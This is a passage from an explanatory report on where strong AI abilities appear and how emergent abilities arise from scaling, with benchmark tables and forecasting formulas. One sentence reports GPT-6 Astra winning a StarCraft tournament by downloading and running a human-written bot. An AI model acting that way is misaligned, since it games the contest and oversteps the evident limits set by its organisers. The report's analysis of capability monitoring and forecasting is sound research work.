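General and specialised models also work well together in theorem proving. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* describes a system in which DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, breaks a theorem into smaller statements and a specialised prover with seven billion parameters proves them.

### Protein structure

For protein structure, the gap is enormous and in the other direction. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, asked four general-purpose models to predict the structures of 180 proteins without tools. The models had to write down the position of one carbon atom for each amino acid. The researchers compared each prediction with the measured structure using the TM-score, on which 1 is a perfect match and anything above about 0.5 usually means that the overall fold is right. They used three sets of 60 proteins:

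| System | FoldBench | CASP16 | Structures published in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Random chain | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ESMFold, a specialised network | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The general-purpose models did little better than a chain that turns at random. Of their 720 answers, 707 were readable, so formatting was not the problem. Length was not the problem either, because the proteins had at most 300 amino acids and an answer needed at most 900 coordinates. Liu and colleagues used a single fixed prompt, and a better one might help somewhat. OpenAI has released newer models since, as thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Neither the prompt nor the age of the models seems likely to account for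 a gap of more than 0.5.

The specialists' advantage comes more from their data than from their architecture. AlphaFold 2 has geometry built into its design, but SimpleFold, a later specialist, uses a standard transformer, and its largest version scores about as well as ESMFold on average. Developers trained these networks on protein sequences and measured structures, and ordinary prose contains almost no information about how the two are related.

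Liu and colleagues also tried to give a language model the ability to predict protein structures. They connected Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model with nine billion parameters, to a network trained on protein sequences at one end and to SimpleFold at the other. The combined system did quite well, with average scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.90 on the complete test sets. Connecting the two specialised networks directly gave 0.82, 0.68 and 0.92, so passing the information through the language model did not improve predictions and made them worse for longer proteins. The two systems had different training schedules, which could explain part of the difference.

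Learning the new skill also lowered the language model's accuracy on 350 general-knowledge and reasoning questions from 77% to 70%. Reducing the share of general text in its training data from 25% to 15% lowered accuracy by another five percentage points without improving the folding.

### Weather

Google DeepMind's weather models GraphCast and GenCast learned from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Their architectures are also specialised. *MAUSAM* (2025) describes GraphCast as a graph network, which passes information between neighbouring places, and GenCast as a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a set of possible forecasts. According to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), GenCast was the first machine-learning model of its kind to clearly beat the leading physics-based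 system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

Their successor, *WeatherNext 3*, takes in live satellite data and makes hourly forecasts of surface conditions on a 0.1-degree grid. According to insider.gr's *Google*, it ranked first in an independent comparison by the company Brightband, ahead of other neural networks and the traditional European and American forecasts.

Xu (2026) finds in the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that no system based on a language model matches specialised neural networks at numerical weather prediction. The size of the output alone would be a serious obstacle. A global grid of 0.1 degrees has 3,600 × 1,800 points, so a language model would have to write about 6.5 million numbers to give the temperature for a single hour. Language models may be more useful for interpreting warnings or coordinating a response, but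 Xu argues that researchers should not report gains in these tasks as better meteorology.

The evidence is mixed on smaller numerical forecasting problems. One study that Xu cites removed the language model from several forecasting systems and found that accuracy stayed the same or improved. A larger re-evaluation found that the language models did help and attributed the earlier result to too few tests.

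### Chess and driving

Chess games, unlike weather data, are short and easy to write as text, but language models still play far worse than engines such as Stockfish. *LLM CHESS* (2025) reports that only one of the models it tested, o3 at its low reasoning setting, beat the average chess.com user.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had general-purpose models play one another at chess without tools. Each model received the position and the previous moves, and lost if it failed four times in a row to give a legal move. Gemini 3 Pro, which came first, rarely had to try again. Weaker models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 often needed more than ten extra attempts in a game, mostly in the later stages, where memorised openings no longer help. Gemini 3 Pro's skill at chess did not carry over to poker, where it lost money. The tests cover models available in February 2026, so newer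 ones may play better.

The transformer architecture can't be what limits these models at chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a Llama language model trained on chess data reached an estimated rating of 2630, around grandmaster level. It estimates a rating of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old general-purpose model, far above what *LLM CHESS* found for most newer ones. The two papers used different tests and prompts, so chess ratings for language models are rough at best.

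Princeton researchers combined the two approaches in a model called Queen. It contains a network from the chess engine Leela, which evaluates the board, and a small language model that writes down a move and the reasons for it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) gives ratings of 2697 for Queen, 2987 for the Leela network alone and 514 for the language model alone. On this scale, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's can expect to score

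1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. The Leela network is 290 points above Queen and so should score about 84% against it. Adding the language model made the moves worse but came with explanations. The figure of 514 may be unfairly low, because a model that has learned to rely on a component will do badly when someone removes it.

There is less direct evidence about driving, where the main difficulty for a large general-purpose model is speed. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres every second, so a decision to brake that took ten seconds would come too late, however good it was. This limits where such a model can run, though it could still work out what to do if given longer. A company can also finetune a general vision model for driving and distil it into a network small enough for the car, which blurs the line between general and specialised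 systems.

### Why the results differ

Much of the data for proteins and weather consists of measurements, which language models see little of in training. In chess, specialists benefit instead from rules that form an exact simulator, so an engine can generate unlimited training games and look ahead through huge numbers of positions during play. General-purpose models can also benefit from automatic checking. Their developers can run a program on a set of tests, or check a formal proof in Lean, and use the result as a reward in reinforcement learning. They have much less commercial reason to do the same for chess.

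In programming and mathematics, general models overtook specialised systems that themselves depended on general models. o1-ioi was a finetuned version of o1, and AlphaProof needed Gemini to translate its training problems. These contests therefore don't show that general models always overtake specialised ones. Narrow networks trained on data from their own field are still ahead in areas such as protein structure, weather and chess. They succeeded without the breadth that the parity networks needed, perhaps because their data already contained the simpler skills.

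The choice of contests also distorts the record. Companies like to enter famous competitions with questions and answers in text, and Samadi and colleagues complain that several have claimed IOI gold medals without disclosing their methods. Researchers who build specialised systems have a reason to publish tasks on which general models fail. Few people would report a failure that everyone expected, such as a chatbot's failure to produce a global weather map.

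### Doing the task or calling a tool

A general-purpose system can also use a specialised network as a tool. WeatherNext 3 supplies the weather information in Google's Gemini app, according to Engadget's *Google's new AI weather model uses live satellite data for higher-resolution forecasts*. A user who asks Gemini about tomorrow's rain gets a good forecast that the language model did not make. In a StarCraft tournament, GPT-6 Astra downloaded and ran a leading human-written bot, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft by Stealing a Human-Created* (2026). Winning that way would show skill at finding and running software, but not at StarCraft.

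Experiments can also blur this difference. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) found Gemini 3.1 Pro about level with a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2200, but the model chose from a list of moves that Stockfish had supplied, which is much easier than finding a move unaided.

Whether an ability comes from the model's weights or a connected tool matters a great deal for prediction, though it may not matter to someone affected by the result. A system gains abilities in the weights through training, but it gains a tool's abilities as soon as someone connects the tool, without any change to the model. Tests of the model alone would not reveal those abilities. The owner can also remove the tool, which is far easier than removing a skill from the weights.

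### Where to expect strong abilities

Whether a network is narrow or general is therefore a poor guide to where a strong ability will appear unless one also looks at the task. If the problem and the answer fit in a few pages, and a program can check the answer, a general-purpose model is likely to become very good at the task. If the task depends on large collections of measurements, a specialised network will probably develop the ability first, and general-purpose systems will gain it by calling that network. Chess suggests that a general-purpose model may be weak at a task only because its developer had no reason to train it for that task, so the weakness could disappear quickly if the developer's priorities changed.

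Monitoring for dangerous abilities has to cover both narrow and general-purpose networks. Narrow networks produced the protein designs that DNA-screening software missed, and a general-purpose model developed cyber skills that Anthropic says it did not train for.

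## How steady training progress produces sudden abilities

As developers make a language model larger or train it for longer, its loss usually falls smoothly, but its score on a given task may stay near zero across several model sizes and then rise sharply. Three-digit addition is a standard example. According to figures that Krakauer and colleagues cite, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

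*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an *emergent ability* as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. This combines two claims, that the ability appears abruptly and that nobody could have foreseen it. The first can be true without the second if someone correctly predicts the model size at which the ability will appear.

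### From loss to score

The loss L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to each right token. In many experiments it follows a power law. In its simplest form, with N for the number of parameters and two positive constants c and α,

L(N) = (c / N)^α

Multiplying the model size N by ten always divides the loss by the same factor, so the loss does not drop suddenly at any size. For ordinary text, researchers add a constant to the formula to account for the part of the text that no model could predict. The constant is unnecessary for sums because each sum has only one right answer.

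Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, show how such a curve can produce a sudden jump in a score. The probability of getting one step right is p = e^(−L). If a task has K steps, the model passes only if all of them are right, and mistakes are independent of each other, then

score = p^K = e^(−K·L)

With ten steps, a success rate of 0.8 per step gives a score of about 0.11, a rate of 0.9 gives 0.35, and a rate of 0.99 gives 0.90. The score rises more than eightfold while the steps become only somewhat more reliable.

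The table below follows an invented family of models in which every tenfold increase in size halves the loss.

| Relative size | Loss per step | Success per step | All ten steps right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 2% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
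| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

On a 200-question test, the first two models would almost certainly score zero. Someone who had seen only those two would find the later scores very surprising, even though the value in the second column halves at every step.

The real addition results fit this picture surprisingly well. If score = e^(−K·L), the logarithm of the score is proportional to the loss per digit. The scores of 1% and 8% then imply that the loss fell by a factor of 1.8 while the model grew by a factor of 2.2. Between the second and third models, the loss fell by a factor of 11 and the size grew by a factor of 13. A single power law would roughly produce both steps, and the second looks dramatic partly because the third model was so much bigger. Three data points can't establish a law, and the digits of a sum aren't really independent, but these results don't require a sudden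 change inside the model.

### The dispute over the "mirage"

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples, from several families of models, of performance that stayed near chance and then rose sharply. The tasks included arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. Some techniques also worked only on large models. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning before answering did not improve its performance on mathematical word problems until training reached about 10²³ FLOP.

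"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" does not treat the scale at which an ability appears as fixed. Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where two larger models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, had not, possibly because it had better training data. GPT-3 also did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI suggested that a different architecture or training objective might help, but a PaLM model with 540 billion parameters later succeeded without the suggested changes.

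They had already considered in their paper that the scoring might create the jumps. On six of the tasks, they found that the loss improved even in small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because if a model's final answers suddenly improve, its intermediate steps must have improved too, and that improvement still has to be explained. Jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model makes a single choice and doesn't have to get a long chain of steps right.

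A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues went further, arguing that most claimed jumps come from the choice of score. They added that tests with too few questions exaggerate the jumps by missing the rare successes of small models. They tested this explanation in three ways.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored the GPT-3 family's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Under exact match, which gives credit only for a perfect answer, performance jumped as model size increased. The same answers improved smoothly when scored by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or changed to correct an answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match.

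Schaeffer and colleagues also reviewed the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests. Over 92% of the claims were based on two scores, exact match and the multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because both scores are very common in language-model testing. In a more direct test, they switched to the Brier score for LaMDA's multiple-choice answers, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gives to the right option.

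A small change in probability can cause a large change in a multiple-choice grade, which answers the objection about classification. Suppose a model raises its probability for the right answer to a multiple-choice question from 0.45 to 0.55. Its grade on that question goes from 0 to 1, but its Brier score only improves from 0.30 to 0.20. The score on a whole test will also jump if the probability of the right answer passes 0.5 on many questions at about the same model size.

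Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced apparent jumps in image networks, where researchers had not reported sudden abilities. They chose harsh scores that made ordinary gradual learning look emergent. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't fully dispel the notion of emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly holds that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others.

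### When every step has to be right

A smoother score removes the jump from the graph, but it doesn't change what the model can do for its user. In the invented family above, the model with 82% success per step makes fewer than two mistakes in ten steps on average, yet it fails the complete task six times out of seven. Many real tasks also depend on getting every step right. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, a proof with one invalid step doesn't prove its conclusion, and an attacker stopped at the eighth of ten layers of a company's defences doesn't reach the data. For these tasks, exact match is the score that corresponds to the practical consequences, and those consequences do change suddenly.

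The argument is much stronger against the claim that such jumps are unpredictable. The success rate per step rises long before the complete task succeeds, and evaluators can measure it in small models as the probability those models give to the right answer. To do this, evaluators need a test with known answers before any model has the ability, so they can't track progress on a task nobody has thought of.

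The model size at which the jump occurs also depends on the system around the model. If software can reliably detect a wrong step and let the model retry it once, a success rate of 0.8 per step rises to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The chance of completing ten steps then rises from 11% to 66% without any change to the weights. A forecast based on the unaided model would therefore place the jump at too large a size.

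Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation assumes that performance on each step improves smoothly. On some tasks it doesn't, and the jump then remains no matter which score researchers use.

### Progress behind a flat score

Parity is such a task. As the experiments with narrow networks showed, a network that has identified all but one of the relevant positions still does no better than chance. Its loss is therefore nearly as flat as its accuracy, and partial credit would not help, because the answer is a single bit.

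The weights still change during this time. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, a 2022 study of parity learning by Boaz Barak and colleagues, found that gradient descent identifies the right positions gradually rather than by luck. The gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant positions, and these small differences add up over many steps. The movement of the weights away from their starting values showed progress well before the accuracy did.

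Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, give a formula for this kind of growth. In their simplified model, the strength R of a skill is the product of two trainable numbers, a and b, roughly like the weights in two successive layers. The larger a is, the faster b grows, and the other way round. If S is full strength and R(0) is the strength at the start, then after training time T

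R(T) / S = 1 / (1 + (S/R(0) − 1)·e^(−rT))

where the rate r is proportional to the learning rate and to how often the skill comes up in the data. This is an S-shaped curve. Suppose a skill starts at 0.1% of full strength. It needs about as long to get from 0.1% to 1% as from 10% to 50%, and slightly more than half the time it takes to reach 90% has passed before it gets to 10%. On an ordinary graph, the first half looks like a plateau. On a logarithmic scale, it is a straight line, and one could extrapolate it. But to draw that line, a researcher has to know which skill to measure.

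Another well-studied case is modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours. The model soon memorised the training sums but got new ones wrong. Its accuracy on new sums rose much later, and abruptly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

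Nanda and colleagues analysed the trained network and found that it represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation, using trigonometric identities. They then measured how much of this method was present at earlier points in training. It had been developing steadily while accuracy on new sums was still poor. Accuracy jumped later, when training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the general method.

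In both cases, the network changed measurably before the jump. But researchers found the measure for modular arithmetic by studying the finished solution, which a developer waiting for an unknown ability does not have.

Language models show a related pattern. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, whose developers had saved copies throughout training. In one task, the prompt gives a sequence of digits ending in 9, then repeats it as far as the 8, and the model has to supply the 9. The probability of the right digit stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 training steps apart. Because this probability is a continuous measure, the choice of score can't explain the jump.

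The ability came from a change in the model's *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that control how much each earlier token is used at each point. The weights a head gives to those tokens are its attention pattern. When the ability appeared, some heads' patterns changed from almost even to concentrated on particular tokens. One head learned to attend to the previous token and another to find the digit to copy, and the task needs both.

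Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy that could do the task and imposed them on the copy just before it, which could not. This recovered most of the performance, so the earlier copy already had nearly everything it needed except the information about which parts of the input to attend to. An ability can be nearly complete without showing in the model's answers, but the researchers needed the later copy to discover this.

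They confirmed the explanation on an artificial task in which they knew the right pattern. The network saw 16 bits, and each of 16 output bits was the parity of three of them, which could be chosen in 560 ways. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly each time the network found the right positions for one output. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the right positions, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In another task, they lengthened the sequence without changing the rule. At the greatest length, with 512 cells in each state, the network made no progress in 10,000 training steps unless it received the same kind of push.

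The results may not carry over to frontier models. The Pythia models in the study all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple, such as copying and completing patterns. The main analysis also used one prompt per task, although the paper reports the same findings with larger sets of prompts.

### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

When a network has only 16 outputs to learn, the steps are visible in its total loss. A language model has far more to learn, and its total loss looks smooth. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, which Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu and colleagues first published in 2023, explains how learning in steps can still produce a smooth total loss. It assumes that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, or "quanta", that the network learns each one abruptly, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

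Nam and colleagues put this into formulas. Number the skills from the most common to the rarest, and let the share of the data that needs skill k follow a power law:

p(k) = A / k^(α+1)

where A makes the shares add up to 1. The total loss is the loss on each skill multiplied by its share, L = Σ p(k)·L(k). If a learned skill has a loss of 0 and an unlearned one has a loss of 1, a network that knows the first n skills has a total loss of

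L(n) = Σ over k > n of p(k), which is roughly proportional to 1 / n^α

If the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its number of parameters N, then L is proportional to 1/N^α, the same kind of power law as before. A skill that comes up half as often takes twice as long to learn, so the number of skills learned after training time T grows as T^(1/(α+1)), and L falls as T^(−α/(α+1)).

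The case α = 1 is easy to calculate:

| Skills learned | Loss remaining, as a share of the original | Share of the remaining loss removed by the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.1% |

When the network learns skill number 1,001, its loss on that skill drops from 1 to 0, but its remaining total loss falls by only a thousandth, so anyone watching only the total would miss the change. Experiments on large models have found exponents well below 1. At α = 0.1, a network needs about a thousand times as many skills to halve its loss, so each new skill changes the total even less.

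In this account, the frequency of a skill in the training data predicts when it will appear. Nam and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that had to learn five parity skills with α = 0.6. By the formula, the fifth skill is about 13 times rarer than the first and so should take about 13 times as long to learn. They fitted one constant to the first skill alone, and the resulting curves matched the appearance of the other four as training time, the amount of data or network size increased. The method also predicted the timing of skills in a transformer.

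This is a real forecast of sudden abilities, but the researchers chose the skills and set their frequencies themselves, which nobody can do for ordinary text.

The skills in these experiments were also completely separate, and each example required only one. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, object that real texts may be very different. A legal letter, for example, requires grammar, arithmetic and some law. The composite parity task also shows that one skill may depend on others, in which case a model could learn a common skill late because it must first learn a rare one.

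Nayak and Varshney propose a different source of sudden abilities. In their theory, a model can combine two skills directly if it has seen enough texts that involve both, and it can combine A with C if it can already combine A with B and B with C. A complex task becomes possible once such chains connect all the skills it needs. The theory treats skills as a random network, in which a link joins two skills the model can combine directly. When each skill has fewer than one link on average, the skills form only small, separate clusters. At 1.5 links, about 58% of skills belong to one giant cluster, and at 3 links about 94% do. The number of links grows gradually with the training data, but the ability to combine most pairs of skills appears quite suddenly around one link per skill.

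If this theory is right, the jump reflects a real change in what a model can do, and testing skills one at a time would not reveal it. Evaluators would have to test pairs of skills and see how many the model can combine. But the theory assumes that if a model can combine one skill with a second, and the second with a third, it can also combine the first with the third. A person who can discuss chemistry in French and cook from French recipes doesn't necessarily know how to use chemistry in cooking.

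Improvement in one skill that many tasks use can also make several abilities appear together. Krakauer and colleagues cite an argument that many so-called emergent abilities come from in-context learning, which improves predictably, along with finetuning to follow instructions. A model that gets better at using the examples in a prompt would improve on every test that gives examples, and a researcher might record each improvement as a separate surprise.

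### The same training with different results

The accounts so far leave out that the same training recipe can produce different models. A developer starts from random weights and usually presents the data in a random order, and software generates both from a number called the *random seed*. Most graphs of ability against size include only one training run per size, so they can't show how much the ability depends on the seed.

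Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the same training with hundreds of random seeds. In their main experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their seed. They changed the size in two separate ways, by varying the number of layers or the number of attention heads.

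At many network sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some networks generalising well to longer numbers and others failing badly. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. But the average score and the share of networks with more than 20% accuracy rose more gradually. The jump in the most common score therefore mostly reflected a gradual change in the odds of success.

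An invented example shows how this misleads. Suppose a model's chance of learning an ability is 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% at four successive sizes, and a developer trains one model at each size. About 74% of the time, the developer will see one clean jump from failure to success. But that jump will come at the third size in only 40% of all cases. In nearly all the rest, it will come at the second or fourth size, or the results will go up and down.

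Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups. They replaced it with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single digit, and still found two groups. This is evidence against the mirage explanation for these tasks, and also against the idea that an ability belongs to one particular model size.

Size still mattered in their results. The successful group appeared abruptly, once the networks had at least three layers in one series or two attention heads in the other. On a counting task, no single-layer network could handle longer sequences, however wide it was. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that also requires a minimum number of layers, and presents this as a strong argument against the view that sudden abilities are a mirage. Such minimums exist, but in the addition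 experiment some runs succeeded at a smaller size than most runs needed. Someone who had trained only one network per size would probably have put the minimum too high.

Training large language models hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so for MMLU the researchers used a shortcut. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They did this 80 times and trained each version further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions:

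| MMLU share of the training data | Results of the 80 versions |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most scored near 0% |
| 10% | Two groups, one near 0% and one at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All scored around or above 25% |

Guessing would score 25%, so a model that scores near 0% has failed to produce an answer in the multiple-choice format. The groups therefore differ mainly in whether the model learned the format, and less in what it knows. With the 10% mixture, a model of 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around chance or better. The smaller model's two groups still appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test gave strong evidence against a single group (p < 0.001). However, the loss on the training data formed one smooth group, so a developer can't tell from a good overall loss which side of the jump a model is on.

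In a third experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler, wrong one that moves the first auxiliary verb. Most models with three layers scored about 70% on sentences where the two rules give different results, because they applied neither rule consistently. Larger models, with six layers, were more likely to follow one rule consistently. Most of them scored 100%, but some had learned the wrong rule and scored 0%.

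Baherwani and colleagues found similar variation in ordinary pretraining. They studied ten Pythia models of each size, which differed in their random starting weights. On the digit-copying task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten models succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The models that succeeded learned the task at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

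Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites a 2021 finding that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have the same effect as redrawing all the weights at random. He adds that rounding inside computer chips also introduces small variations. A developer who reuses the same seed may therefore not get quite the same model.

When chance affects whether a model acquires an ability, the score of a single failed run gives no warning of that ability, but the results of many runs can. If 5% of runs at some size acquire an ability, one run will miss it 95% of the time, while 20 runs have a 64% chance of including at least one success. Training small models many times can therefore reveal an ability before it becomes typical, and the rising share of successes gives some idea of the odds for a larger model. Because larger models succeeded more reliably in most of these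 experiments, chance may matter less for abilities well within a frontier model's reach. For an ability near the edge of that reach, a company that trains its largest model once can't tell from the odds alone whether that run will succeed.

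## Predicting a model's abilities before it is trained

A company that will train its largest model only once needs to forecast the model's abilities before training starts. It can do this by training smaller models, studying its own earlier ones, or comparing models that other companies have published. Each method requires predicting both the new model's loss and what a model with that loss can do. Researchers are good at predicting the loss but much worse at predicting particular abilities from it.

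### From compute to loss, and from loss to scores

The oldest method starts with a series of small models trained by the same recipe. The developer measures the loss of each and fits a scaling law to the results. A common form is

L(C) = c / C^γ + h

where C is the training compute and c, γ and h are fitted constants. The last one, h, is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, also give the version that separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

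L(N, D) = a / N^α + b / D^β + e

With this version, a developer can compare a large model trained on little text with a small model trained on more text before paying to train either.

Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the last, reach losses of 2.60, 2.40 and 2.24. The improvements are 0.20 and 0.16, so the second is 0.8 times the first. If that ratio holds, the next improvement should be about 0.13, and a fourth model with ten times the compute of the third should reach a loss of about 2.11. If the pattern continued forever, the loss would approach 1.60.

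The second step turns the loss into a score on a task. In the best case, according to Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, the score follows a formula such as

score = a · exp(c · L) + b

with constants fitted separately for each task. If a = 1, b = 0 and c = −K, this is the earlier formula for a task with K steps that all have to be right. Researchers often use the loss here instead of compute, because two models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, tend to get similar scores if they have the same loss.

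Extrapolating from smaller models can work across a very large gap in compute. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, credit OpenAI with predicting GPT-4's performance on a task from models with a thousandth of the compute. But those smaller models could already do some of the task. If all the smaller models score at chance, there is no trend to extrapolate.

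Lourie and colleagues tested how often the second step works. They took 46 tasks on which Samir Gadre and colleagues had tested a range of models in 2024, and sorted them by how the score changed with loss. Scores on only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to fit the formula well. On the other 28, the score got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, was too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. Many of the tasks came from well-known tests, so obscure material can't explain the poor fits.

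The text used to measure the loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. When they measured the loss on text from C4, both groups of models followed the same curve. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at common sense for a given loss. On CoQA, which tests answers to questions in a conversation, switching from C4 text to code reversed which training collection looked better. This is plausibly because training on more code lowers the loss on code without much improving conversational ability.

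Small differences in the test can change the curve too. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second project, by Ian Magnusson and colleagues. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the score changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean scaling law in Magnusson's. One difference was that Gadre's team offered fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's team found no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was clearer in Gadre's results, where the models covered a wider range.

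The BoolQ case is a reason not to treat 39% as a general success rate. Some of the failures may come from using too few models or models that are too similar, and the models in the second project had at most a billion parameters. Lourie and colleagues say their result describes current practice and that better techniques might make these forecasts reliable. For now, a developer has to check whether performance on each task scales predictably, and can do that only once some models have begun to succeed at it.

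### Finetuning small models to find the threshold

Snell and colleagues address the harder case, in which every existing model scores at chance. Their method relies on finetuning: models finetuned on a task begin to succeed at a higher loss, meaning while they are weaker, than models that are only prompted. More finetuning examples raise this threshold further. The researchers measure how the threshold falls as they use fewer examples, then estimate where it would be with almost none.

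1. Take copies of a small model saved at different points in its pretraining, so that they have different losses.
2. Finetune each copy on the task several times, with a different number of examples each time, and test it.
3. For each number of examples, find the loss E at which the score starts to rise above its floor.
4. Fit a formula for how E depends on the number of examples, D.
5. Set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The formula then gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without finetuning.

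The researchers describe the score with a line that is flat until the loss falls below E and then rises:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the floor and A is the slope. The threshold itself follows

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

They fit both formulas to all the results at once, but a simplified example with α = 1 shows the idea. Suppose models finetuned on 5,000 examples start to succeed at a loss of 2.20, and those finetuned on 500 at 2.10. Each tenfold reduction in examples lowers the threshold by 0.10, so the threshold should be 1.90 for a model given only five examples in its prompt. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.05 would learn that the loss must fall by another 0.15 before the ability appears, even though the model still scores no better than chance when prompted.

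Snell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: the MMLU exams, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), CommonsenseQA and judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). They made their predictions with copies of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, and checked them against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. They counted all four predictions as successful because each was within 0.1 *nats* (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms) of the true threshold.

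They then removed the best small models to see how early the method would have worked:

| Task | Furthest successful prediction, as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| School mathematics | 3.9 |
| Grammatical judgement | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

Even the best of these gives only a short warning. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so a method that looks ahead by a factor of four would have covered only a small part of that increase. The results were also slightly uneven, as one prediction for school mathematics just missed the 0.1 limit even though the predictions on either side of it succeeded.

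The method can help developers choose training data. The two versions of OpenLLaMA differ only in their training text, and the second begins to do well on MMLU earlier. Snell and colleagues correctly predicted this from the small models. Such predictions could save a developer from training a large model on each collection of text.

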